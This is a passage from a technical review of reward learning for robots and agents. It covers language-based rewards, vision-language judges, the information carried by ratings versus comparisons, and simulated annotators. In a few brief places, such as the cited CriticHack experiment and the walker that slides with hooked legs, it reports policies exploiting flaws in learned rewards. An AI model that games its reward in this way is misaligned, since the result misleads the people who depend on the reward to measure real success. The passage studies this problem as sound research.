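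They imagine a guide who can tell a tourist one thing about mushrooms. The tourist then visits $H$ patches, each with three mushrooms, and picks one from each. The guide can see only the first patch. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The value of a message is its average benefit over all the patches:

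$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}$$

Suppose an instruction earns the tourist 2 points in the first patch but only 0.4 in a typical later one, where the named mushroom is often missing. A description earns 1.5 points in the first patch and 1 in each later one. The instruction is better if the tourist visits only one patch, but over four patches the description averages 1.13 points per patch and the instruction 0.8. In simulations, a guide who expected many patches would describe a colour that was absent from the first patch, because that colour mattered most in later ones.

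After exclusions, the data comprised 2,772 messages from 99 participants. They behaved much as the model predicted, mostly choosing instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when there would be two or four. A listener who receives an instruction can therefore infer that the guide was probably thinking about the present patch, and should generalise cautiously. An algorithm that inferred both the reward and the guide's horizon earned 0.94 per future patch, compared with 0.79 for one that took each message literally. Most of the improvement came from instructions, because an instruction taken literally gives no information about any other mushroom.

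A reward model has to supply rewards for many future states, so a description such as "dragging a foot is bad" should be more useful to it than an instruction such as "lift the left foot now". But participants in the mushroom study picked their messages from menus with fixed meanings. Descriptions could have a smaller advantage if the listener also had to work out what counts as dragging.

### Matching behaviour to a sentence

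Researchers can list the features of coloured shapes, but listing those of camera images is much harder. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) use no such list in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. Their method, LOReL, trains a classifier $R$ that takes an image from the start of an episode, a later image and a sentence. $R$ outputs the probability that the change from the first image to the second fulfils the sentence, and this probability is the reward.

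The training videos came from another project, in which a robot arm practised at a desk with two drawers, a cabinet and various objects. In many of the 3,000 episodes, the arm achieved little. Crowd workers watched the videos and wrote down what the robot did, phrased as a command. If the arm reached for a marker but failed to grasp it, they were supposed to write "reach to the marker" and not "pick up the marker", so that a failed attempt at one task became a successful example of another. Each episode received two annotations, which gave 6,000 in total, with 1,699 different wordings. The researchers then removed the episodes in which workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell, which left 1,600 episodes.

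These annotations supply only positive examples. LOReL makes negative ones in two ways. It pairs a sentence with images from an episode that has a different sentence, and it also pairs a sentence with its own images in reverse order, so that an opening drawer seems to close. Training minimises

$$L = -\log R(s_0, s_T, l) - \log\big(1 - R(s_0', s_T', l')\big)$$

where $(s_0, s_T, l)$ is a matching pair of images with its sentence and $(s_0', s_T', l')$ is one of the negative examples. Some of the negatives are wrong. The two most common annotations were "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer", which mean the same but count as different sentences. Nair and colleagues accept such errors because the classifier learned a useful reward anyway.

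A classifier cannot learn English from a few thousand annotations, so LOReL first passes each sentence through DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on large amounts of text. DistilBERT turns the sentence into 768 numbers, and the classifier only has to learn how these numbers relate to the images.

The robot plans with a second network, which predicts what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions. The robot samples 48 sequences of five actions and scores each predicted outcome with the classifier. It then samples again near the highest-scoring sequences. After three rounds it carries out the best sequence, and it repeats this procedure until 30 steps have passed.

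On the real robot, LOReL succeeded in 66% of trials across five tasks, with ten trials per task. Success ranged from 90% for opening the left drawer to 40% for opening the right one. The success criteria were lenient, since the drawers started slightly open and had to move only an inch, and moving the stapler any distance counted.

In ablations, removing the reversed images reduced success to 36%. The robot reached for the marker and the cabinet as well as before, but it never opened the right drawer or moved the stapler. Without reversed examples, a classifier can do well in training by recognising that a drawer is in view, whether or not it opened. Keeping the "do nothing" episodes was even more harmful, reducing success to 26%. In a simulator with 50,000 episodes, however, removing the reversed images lowered success only from 56% to 55%, so their importance probably depends on how much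 data there is and how varied the scenes are.

LOReL cannot learn anything that two images don't show, such as closing a drawer slowly, an example Nair and colleagues give. This would be a serious limitation for the walker. An image at the start and another with the robot further right could come from a robot that ran, one that hopped, or the one that hooked its legs together and slid.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea while the agent is still learning. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, an agent called IMAGINE starts with no task and moves around a flat simulated world of animals, plants and furniture. After each episode, a simulated annotator describes what the agent happened to achieve, for example "grasp red cat". These descriptions are used to train a classifier that predicts whether a scene satisfies a description.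 The descriptions given after an episode serve as positive examples for it, and any others the agent has heard before serve as negative ones.

The agent can then choose a sentence as its goal and use the classifier as its reward, without further help. It can also form new goals by exchanging words. After hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Fewer than half of the invented goals are achievable, so the agent spends some of its time on impossible ones, such as feeding furniture.

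The practice still helps. On goals that the annotator never described, agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. For example, the annotator described animals growing, which takes food or water, but never plants growing, which requires water. At first, agents brought plants food and water equally often. But the classifier already rewarded only the scenes in which the plant had grown, so with practice the agents gradually learned to bring water.

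Occasional descriptions were enough. Agents that invented goals and had an annotator in only 10% of episodes did about as well on undescribed goals as agents that had an annotator in every episode but invented no goals. This is encouraging because fewer descriptions mean less work for annotators, but the annotator here was a program that never made mistakes and used a small fixed grammar.

### Adding reasons to a comparison

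Peng and colleagues have the annotator compare two examples as usual, and also describe in words which features decided the choice. They assume that any feature the annotator leaves out was irrelevant, so they swap its values between the two examples and record the result as a new comparison with the same answer.

An annotator compares two mushrooms, each described by its poison content and height. The first is $\langle 0, 1\rangle$ and the second is $\langle 10, 2\rangle$. The annotator prefers the first and gives poison as the reason. The method then swaps the heights, which gives $\langle 0, 2\rangle$ and $\langle 10, 1\rangle$, and records that the first is still better.

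Suppose the reward is a weighted sum with weights $w_1$ for poison and $w_2$ for height. The annotator's answer implies that

$$w_2 > 10w_1 + 2w_2, \quad\text{or}\quad 10w_1 + w_2 < 0$$

This alone would allow $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = -1$, which means that poison is harmless and shorter mushrooms are better. The synthetic comparison implies that

$$2w_2 > 10w_1 + w_2, \quad\text{or}\quad 10w_1 - w_2 < 0$$

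which excludes that explanation. Together, the two conditions require $10w_1 < -|w_2|$. Poison must be bad, and ten units of it must matter more than one unit of height. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the two comparisons also pull $w_2$ in opposite directions with equal force when it is zero, so on their own they give the model no reason to care about height.

The number of synthetic comparisons grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features that differ. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the annotator mentions one, there are $2^5 - 1 = 31$ ways to swap some or all of the other five. Peng and colleagues considered giving the unmentioned features any value, but chose the more cautious approach of only swapping them, because a feature that didn't matter when comparing these two mushrooms may matter when comparing others.

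Even the cautious version can produce false answers. Suppose the feature the annotator mentions adds 3 to the preferred mushroom's lead, and four others that seemed too minor to mention add 1 each, for a total lead of 7. If the method swaps all four, the lead becomes $3 - 4 = -1$. The annotator would now choose the other mushroom, but the method records the original answer.

This problem is smallest when few features matter. In simulations with six features, the method needed fewer comparisons than the ordinary one to reach an accurate reward, and the gain was largest when only one feature affected the reward. Answers from 36 paid participants produced the same pattern. These experiments also included a separate question about each feature, such as which mushroom had the better colour, and a second loss term for the answers. Both additions helped, and the combination worked best.

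The methods interpret omissions differently. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic learner treats an unmentioned feature as undesirable, while Peng and colleagues treat it as irrelevant. IMAGINE treats a description as false if the annotator doesn't give it. If an annotator watches the walker and says only "it runs fast", any of these interpretations could be right, or the annotator may not have noticed the foot. Each rule suits the instructions its annotators received, so anyone collecting descriptions should tell annotators how the system will interpret what they leave out.

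### Pretrained models as judges

The methods so far either learn the link between words and behaviour from their own data or have a researcher write it down. A model already trained on many images and captions might supply the link ready-made. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea through 114 methods.

The early versions, up to about 2024, took three forms. VLM-RM and similar methods used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives an image and its caption similar lists. The reward is the similarity between the list for the current image, $u(s)$, and the list for the written goal, $v(l)$:

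$$r(s) = \frac{u(s) \cdot v(l)}{\lVert u(s) \rVert \, \lVert v(l) \rVert}$$

This requires no annotation, but a single image shows little about movement: a picture of the walker in mid-stride fits "running forwards" about as well as "running backwards". RL-VLM-F instead gave a vision-language model two images and the goal, and had it choose the image that better matched the goal. It then trained an ordinary reward model on these choices, so the written goal replaced human annotation.

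In the third form, a language model writes the reward function as computer code, as in Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards. If asked for a walker that runs without dragging its feet, the model might write a formula that adds forward speed and subtracts a penalty whenever a foot slides along the ground. A programmer can read this formula and correct it, which is impossible with a neural network's weights. But the formula can fail in all the ways a hand-written reward can, and it can use only quantities the program has access to. The walker's 17 numbers don't include whether a foot is touching the ground, so the code would have to calculate this from the height of the torso and the joint angles. On a real robot that has only a camera, the program may not have access to any such quantities.

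More recent methods mostly use a vision-language model to judge a whole video. *D&A* (2026) prompts the model to turn a sentence into a scale. The model first defines what the scene would look like with the task entirely finished, then estimates, for each frame, the percentage of progress towards that state. The prompt includes a reminder that a robot can also undo progress.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such judgements are. They gave 22 models 2,831 robot videos, each with a written task, and asked for a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They compared the answers with grades that people had checked. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, had an average error of 0.69 grades. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91. If all five grades were equally common, a model that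 always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Accuracy also varied greatly between collections of videos. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another.

Lee and colleagues then trained their own model and faced the same shortage of negative examples as LOReL, because most public robot videos show successes. They kept the videos but changed the task descriptions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short to get unfinished attempts. The resulting model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error of all the models, 0.67. For a smaller version, leaving out both kinds of artificial failure raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45.

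They also used these grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

A difference of 0.24 grades in average error therefore accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. With two tasks and 20 trials each, the exact percentages are uncertain, but in simulations with several reward models, accuracy also correlated with the robot's eventual success, at 0.83. The robot still performed best when it learned from the person's judgements, even though these consisted only of success or failure.

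### Testing the link between words and features

A method can succeed on its own tasks without showing that it can identify which features people's words refer to. In the experiments with coloured shapes, Sumers and colleagues wrote by hand a list that mapped "pink", "magenta" and "purple" to the same colour. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate people's remarks about flights into a list of eight known features, such as price and number of stops. The translated remarks improved the learned reward even though the wording was messy, but the features were already defined and named. The researchers acknowledge that linking an ambiguous description to what a robot perceives is much harder.

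To test LOReL on new wording with the same meaning, Nair and colleagues asked nine volunteers to rephrase the commands for its simulated tasks creatively. For example, "turn faucet left" became "spin nozzle left". The success rate fell from 56% to 46% with DistilBERT, a pretrained sentence encoder, and from 40% to 21% with an encoder trained from scratch. Pretraining on text, without any images, therefore supplies much of the knowledge that two phrases mean the same thing.

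Recombining familiar words is harder, and success depends heavily on the format of the state. Instead of images, IMAGINE receives a list of objects, each with its type, colour, size and position, and its networks process every object in the same way. When Colas and colleagues gave the policy a network that took in the whole scene at once, success on undescribed goals dropped from 76% to 15%, and inventing goals no longer helped. The agent's ability to grow a plant after hearing only about growing animals therefore depended on the researchers' division of the world into objects.

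The hardest test is whether a reward depends on the feature that the sentence names or on something that usually accompanies it. In a successful video, time passes and the arm moves as the object approaches its destination, so a model could give sensible scores by tracking any of the three. Liang and colleagues built a benchmark to separate them, using 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. In some, the robot wipes the table but leaves the stain, or puts an object neatly in the wrong place. Annotators marked when each part of the task was achieved and when any part was undone.

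The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including current general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Given several finished attempts at the same task, the top three evaluators picked the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for random choice.

They were much worse at detecting setbacks along the way. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall balance between detecting setbacks and avoiding false reports. Given a whole video in order, it detected 24% of the setbacks, and 74% of those it reported were real. Given two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of its reports were real. The smaller version of RoboReward detected 4%, partly because five grades are too coarse to register most changes. A common older test would not have revealed this weakness, because it checks only whether scores rise during successful videos,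 and a score that simply tracked elapsed time would get a perfect result.

Errors in which the robot put an object in the wrong place gave the clearest evidence that the instruction did not fully determine the reward. General-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly well, but they signalled a setback after a wrong placement barely more often than at any other time. A drop looks bad whatever the instruction was, but a wrong placement looks like success unless it is checked against the instruction. Specialised reward models did better, though none detected more than half of these errors. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced one of the two models that detected them best, includes examples in which predicted progress stays low while a robot smoothly does the wrong thing, but the benchmark indicates that such examples are not typical.

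More than a third of the single-camera views in the benchmark gave incomplete evidence about the task. Human annotators in the original comparison method could answer "can't tell", but none of the 27 evaluators could report missing evidence. When a view showed nothing relevant, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

How much these errors matter depends on what the reward is used for. Picking the best of ten finished attempts requires only a roughly correct ranking. Reinforcement learning requires a more accurate reward, because policies exploit errors in it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, *CriticHack*, in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward could make the robot complete its task more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

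## Mathematical results on what one answer is worth

With a formula for the probability of each answer, we can also calculate how much information an answer conveys. The usual unit is the *bit*, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A comparison without ties therefore conveys at most 1 bit. A choice among $n$ classes conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 1.58 bits for "bad", "neutral" and "good" and 3.32 bits for a ten-point scale.

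### How imbalance and errors reduce the information

An answer reaches this maximum only if all the possible answers are equally common. If answer $i$ has frequency $p_i$, the average information is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An annotator who rates 60% of clips bad, 30% neutral and 10% good conveys 1.30 bits per rating, compared with 1.58 if the three ratings were equally common. Category labels can lose far more. Suppose 2% of segments are split equally among four wanted categories and the rest are irrelevant. Hussonnois and colleagues saw that 2% share with one simulated robot when they picked segments at random. A label then conveys about 0.18 bits, compared with 2.32 if the five answers were equally common, because the annotator almost always answers "irrelevant". Of the 0.18 bits, 0.14 concern whether the segment is wanted and only 0.04 concern which category it shows.

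Mistakes reduce the information further. If two clips are equally likely to be the better one and the annotator picks correctly 73% of the time, a comparison conveys 0.16 bits. At 90% accuracy, it conveys 0.53 bits. A rating with three equally common classes that is right 60% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two classes, conveys 0.21 bits. The answer to a question with fewer options can therefore convey more information if people answer it more reliably.

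### Scores against comparisons

Scores can never be worse than comparisons if a direct comparison contains the same errors as the difference between two scores, because sorting the scores gives the comparisons and processing data cannot add information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argue that this condition can fail, since their crowd workers usually made fewer errors when comparing directly. They then worked out how much smaller the errors have to be for comparisons to give better estimates.

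Suppose there are $d$ clips, and clip $j$ has a true quality $w_j$. A score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma_c^2$:

$$y = w_j + \varepsilon$$

For a comparison of clips $a$ and $b$, the annotator perceives the difference in quality with a normal error of variance $\sigma_o^2$, but reports only its sign:

$$y = \text{sign}(w_a - w_b + \varepsilon)$$

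This is Thurstone's model from 1927, which differs from Bradley–Terry mainly in using the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

The researchers calculated the *minimax error*, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method when the true qualities are the hardest ones for it. With $n$ scores spread evenly, each clip gets $n/d$ of them, and averaging gives an error per clip of

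$$E_{\text{score}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For 100 clips, 1,000 scores and $\sigma_c = 1$, this is 0.1. With $n$ comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and $n$ large enough, the error per clip lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comp}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

If every clip's quality lies between $-B$ and $B$, the qualities of two clips can differ by at most $2B$. The number $\kappa$ is the probability that the annotator judges a pair with this gap correctly, multiplied by the probability that the annotator judges it wrongly.

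Both errors depend on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, so $d$ and $n$ cancel in the ratio of the errors. Comparisons are better whenever $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scores are better whenever $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$, whatever the number of clips or answers. This is surprising, since one might expect comparisons, which give only one bit each, to do worse relative to scores as the number of clips grows. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the analysis of comparisons to a broader class of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

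The theorem's constants are too far apart to settle most practical cases. If $B$ and $\sigma_o$ are both 1, $\kappa$ is about 0.022, and the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if $\sigma_c$ exceeds about 100, and that scores are better only if $\sigma_c$ is below about 0.004. A standard large-sample approximation gives a more useful figure for clips of nearly equal quality, where the error from comparisons is about $0.79\,d\sigma_o^2/n$. Comparisons are then better if $\sigma_o$ is less than about $1.13\,\sigma_c$. Subtracting two independent scores makes $\sigma_o$ about $1.41\,\sigma_c$, which is above this threshold, so comparisons derived from scores lose information. Direct comparisons can be better only because people don't compare clips by scoring each one and subtracting.

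Comparisons become less informative about the size of the reward gap between two clips as the gap widens, because the annotator gives the same answer nearly every time. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, for this reason, the number of comparisons required in theory under Bradley–Terry can grow exponentially with the range of returns. Wide gaps help if the aim is only to rank the clips. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that an error in the learned reward reverses the order of two clips only if it exceeds the gap between them.

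The choice of pairs matters too. Two groups of clips can be ranked against each other only if a chain of comparisons links them. If an annotator compares runs only with runs and jumps only with jumps, no amount of data can show how the runs rank against the jumps. Comparing each clip only with its neighbours in a line links all the clips, but errors accumulate along the line, and the error per clip grows at least as fast as $d^2/n$. Comparing every clip with a single reference clip keeps the error per clip proportional to $d/n$.

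These results assume that errors are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance for every clip. They also assume that the researcher knows $\sigma_o$ and $B$ and chooses the pairs in advance. An annotator who becomes stricter during a session makes errors that are not independent, and one who gives only whole grades from 1 to 5 doesn't fit the scoring model. The analysis also estimates each clip's quality separately, whereas a reward model generalises from one clip to another, so the number of clips is only a rough stand-in for the complexity of the reward.

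### Biased ratings and graded comparisons

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, allow for systematic bias in ratings. They study problems with a single decision and assume that the average rating rises with the true reward but may distort it. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the reward. Rewards of 0 and 0.1 then produce average ratings of 0 and 0.01, so telling poor options apart takes many ratings. With $n$ ratings, the resulting policy's shortfall in reward can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it can take 16 times as many ratings. With $n$ unbiased comparisons, the shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

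But this biases only the ratings. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both formats, in a problem with two options, the ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed was below $0.25\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating errors. Learning from ratings therefore took fewer answers whenever $\sigma^2$ was at most 4, which is a lot of noise on a scale from 0 to 1. The result depends heavily on how reliable the comparisons are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a rationality coefficient of 1, the annotator picks the better option at most 73% of the time. A more reliable annotator would need to make fewer comparisons.

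Researchers can also train a model on the differences between numerical ratings. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider ratings with an unknown offset that is the same for every option in a given situation, for example because annotators mark all attempts at one task harshly. Subtracting two ratings from the same situation removes the offset, so differences are more attractive when the offsets are large. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features, neither raw ratings nor differences are always better, because the differences can vary too little in some features to estimate their weights well.

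Annotators can also say how much better one clip is than another. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) code such answers as numbers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. They assume that the average answer equals the share of people who would prefer the first option. If that share is 0.8, yes-or-no answers are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and their variance is 0.16. With ties allowed, the same average could come from answering 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which lowers the variance to 0.06.

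Liu and colleagues prove that finer answers of this kind never increase the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new data, though not necessarily better performance. For one of the two models in their test on language-model responses, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 77% with two levels to 80% with three and 81% with five. They generated the labels to satisfy the central assumption, so the test doesn't show whether people's answers satisfy it. To make this more likely, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

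Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a more basic limit in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. No algorithm can always find the model people prefer overall if it knows only how they rank the responses to each prompt. For example, suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error in response to one prompt, while another slightly improves the style of its responses to two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would prefer the first.

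The Bradley–Terry model is used to estimate the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. But nearly everyone would choose the corrected response whether the error was dangerous or just an obvious spelling mistake, and most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay for the improvement. They prove that enough such answers identify the best model if the amounts measure value consistently. Ordinary ratings don't meet this condition, because a 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a 1.

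### The undetermined constant

Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine the zero point of the reward, since adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step changes both totals equally. The constant is harmless if every trajectory has the same length, because every return then shifts by the same amount. But if a trial ends when the robot falls, trajectories differ in length, and the constant shifts the returns of longer ones more. The table gives the returns for three behaviours of the walker under rewards that fit the comparisons equally well.

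| Behaviour | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ | $c = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps, at 0 per step | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Runs for 500 steps and falls, at 0.5 per step | 250 | 750 | −250 |
| Falls after 10 steps, at 0 per step | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The best of these is running if $c$ is 0, standing still if it is 1 and falling immediately if it is −1. Two test environments in *DERAIL* (2020) isolate the problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states or end the trial, and every step earns +1 in the first environment and −1 in the second. An annotator comparing equally long segments would call every pair a tie in both environments, but the agent should keep moving in the first and end the trial in the second.

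*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers one remedy, which is to treat a finished trial as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of 0. If a fall ends the trial at step 40 of a 100-step segment, adding $c$ to the reward for every state except the final one changes the segment's total by $40c$, compared with $100c$ for a segment without a fall. Comparing the two therefore provides information about $c$. Christiano and colleagues instead removed early endings from their experiments, replacing them with a penalty in the robot tasks and hiding them from the agent in the Atari games. They did this because early endings reveal something about the task even without a reward, but equal lengths also make the constant harmless.

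Absolute judgements can determine the constant if the model gives them a zero point. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) models yes-or-no feedback on one segment as positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-R})$, so a total reward of 0 gets a positive answer half the time. However, the reward at which a person starts calling a clip good may differ from the reward at which continuing a trial becomes better than ending it. The category reward from the skill-discovery method also has a fixed zero, but it is never positive because it is the logarithm of a probability. On its own, it would therefore encourage early falls, as would a rating scale with only negative grades.

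### Labels and comparisons with many categories

Hussonnois and colleagues argue that labels become more efficient than comparisons as the number of categories grows. Let $|C|$ be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let $p$ be the probability that a random segment is irrelevant. If the wanted categories are equally common, each has probability

$$q = \frac{1-p}{|C|-1}$$

They count a label as informative if it names any wanted category, which has probability $1-p$, however many categories there are. Because a comparison doesn't identify a category, they first choose one, such as running, and then ask about a random pair. They count the answer as informative if the first segment belongs to that category and the second doesn't. Since the segments are independent, the probability is

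$$q(1-q) = \frac{1-p}{|C|-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{|C|-1}\right)$$

As $|C|$ grows, the second factor approaches 1, and the whole expression falls in proportion to $1/|C|$. This is their Proposition 1.

The proposition counts a label as informative if it names any wanted category, but counts a comparison only if it concerns the chosen one. For running alone, a random label is informative with probability $q$, which also falls as $1/|C|$. The proof counts only one order of the pair, although the answer is just as useful if the running segment comes second. Counting both orders gives $2q(1-q)$, which is almost twice the probability for a label when $q$ is small, because a comparison shows two segments.

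Comparisons still require more queries in total, because each comparison serves only the chosen category, whereas one set of labels serves all of them. Suppose half of the segments are irrelevant and the researcher wants an average of 20 informative answers per category. With four equally common wanted categories, $q$ is 0.125, so labels require $20/0.125 = 160$ queries. Comparisons require $4 \times 20/(0.125 \times 0.875) \approx 730$ by the proof's count, or half that if both orders of a pair are counted. The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of categories, while the number of comparisons grows roughly with its square.

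| Type of query | 4 wanted categories | 16 wanted categories |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | 160 | 640 |
| Comparison on one category, counted as in the proof | 730 | 10,600 |
| Comparison on one category, counting both orders | 370 | 5,300 |
| Pair judged on every category | 91 | 330 |
| Label or one-category comparison, with perfectly chosen segments | 80 | 320 |

The fourth row assumes that the annotator says, for every category, which segment is the better example. Each pair then covers all the categories, so the number of pairs no longer grows quadratically. But with 16 categories, the annotator would have to make 16 judgements for each of the 330 pairs, or about 5,300 in total. It would be quicker to say "the first is running, the second is irrelevant", which amounts to labelling both segments. That would take about 660 labels, close to the 640 in the first row. The advantage of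 labels therefore comes from letting the annotator name the category, which a comparison question would fix in advance.

The last row shows the effect of choosing segments well. If a predictor could already recognise every category, a researcher could show a probable run when asking about running, or pair it with a different behaviour for a comparison. Every query would then be informative, and both formats would need 20 queries per category. Hussonnois and colleagues' method chooses segments for labelling in this way, so the proposition, which assumes random segments, does not show how well either format can perform. But a predictor has to learn from earlier answers, so random sampling better describes the start of training. Also, no selection method can find a jump if the policy has never produced one.

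Labels can lose their advantage if the categories are unequally common. Suppose half of the segments are irrelevant, one of the four wanted categories accounts for 1%, and the other three share the remaining 49% equally. Getting 20 examples of the rare category takes about 2,000 random labels. Comparisons need about 1,010 queries for that category and 220 for the other three, or 1,230 in total. However, the annotator would watch about 2,460 clips for the comparisons and 2,000 for the labels, so which format is faster depends on how long answering takes relative to watching.

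The definition of an informative answer also favours labels. It excludes a comparison between two segments of running, although that comparison may be the only way to learn which run is better. But it excludes some useful labels too, since "irrelevant" doesn't count as informative even though it teaches the predictor what to reject. The calculation is therefore about finding examples of each category, and would not apply to an annotator who already has plenty of runs and wants the robot to run well.

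## Experiments with simulated annotators on single tasks

Theorems can bound how useful an answer can be, but experiments are needed to show whether an agent trained on such answers learns a task such as walking. Most of these experiments use a simulated annotator instead of a person. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the new algorithms for learning from comparisons had been tested with people other than the researchers who developed them.

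### How a simulated annotator works

The simplest simulated annotator compares two segments by adding up the hidden reward, usually the task's hand-written reward, over each and picking the one with the larger total. It rates a segment by checking which of several intervals its total falls into.

Simulating annotators saves a lot of time. At four seconds per answer, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. The broadest study of feedback types used five sets of that size for each of ten tasks. The comparisons alone would take a person over 550 hours. The hidden reward also gives an exact score for the trained agent, which isn't available when the goal exists only in someone's head.

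People make mistakes, so in *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined five imperfect annotators to test alongside the perfect one.

| Annotator | How it departs from perfect answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the gap |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both segments are poor |
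| Tying | Calls two segments equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

For the short-sighted annotator, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken annotators. On a four-legged robot, annotators that skipped or tied some pairs produced better results than the perfect annotator, which had to choose every time. Results can depend on how the annotator handles unclear cases as well as on the algorithm.

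### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

Metz and colleagues compared their regression on ten-point ratings with five other kinds of feedback on ten tasks. Six tasks involved simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving.

| Feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal intervals and grades each segment from 1 to 10 |
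| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher return and leaves out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Has an expert agent perform the task, and treats the result as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | Has an expert agent start from the same state as a segment, and treats its attempt as better than the original if it earns more |
| "Description" | Groups similar states and actions into a cluster and gives the cluster's average reward |
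| "Descriptive preference" | Picks which of two clusters has the higher average reward |

Each feedback type had 10,000 segments or clusters per task. The segments lasted up to 50 steps and came from 20 stages in the training of expert agents. The researchers made five such datasets, fitted reward models to them, and trained new agents on the finished models. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting all the feedback at the start could fail because the agent moved on to behaviour that the feedback did not cover. The data here already included expert behaviour, which a project starting from scratch would not have.

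With error-free feedback, agents trained on some feedback types matched the expert agents on three tasks. On other tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best on Swimmer. Across the tasks, other feedback types did as well as comparisons or better.

Reducing the number of answers hurt ratings and descriptions more than comparisons. This matters because 10,000 answers is far more than the 700 human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each robot task. However, the smaller datasets used rating intervals and clusters calculated from all 10,000 items, so they don't exactly represent a small project.

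Metz and colleagues also added random errors in proportion to the range of each type of feedback. At a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation of the errors in ratings was set to one grade. For comparisons, they added the noise to the segments' returns, so it mostly reversed pairs with similar returns. Reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's performance, perhaps because it made the reward model rely less on tiny differences between segments.

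These results depend on what counts as equal noise. A person who misjudges a clip by one grade in ten might not misjudge a cluster's reward by a tenth of its range. The researchers also warn that their scheme may underestimate human errors in comparisons, since people sometimes misclick or misunderstand a question even when the difference is large.

### Why the "descriptions" did well

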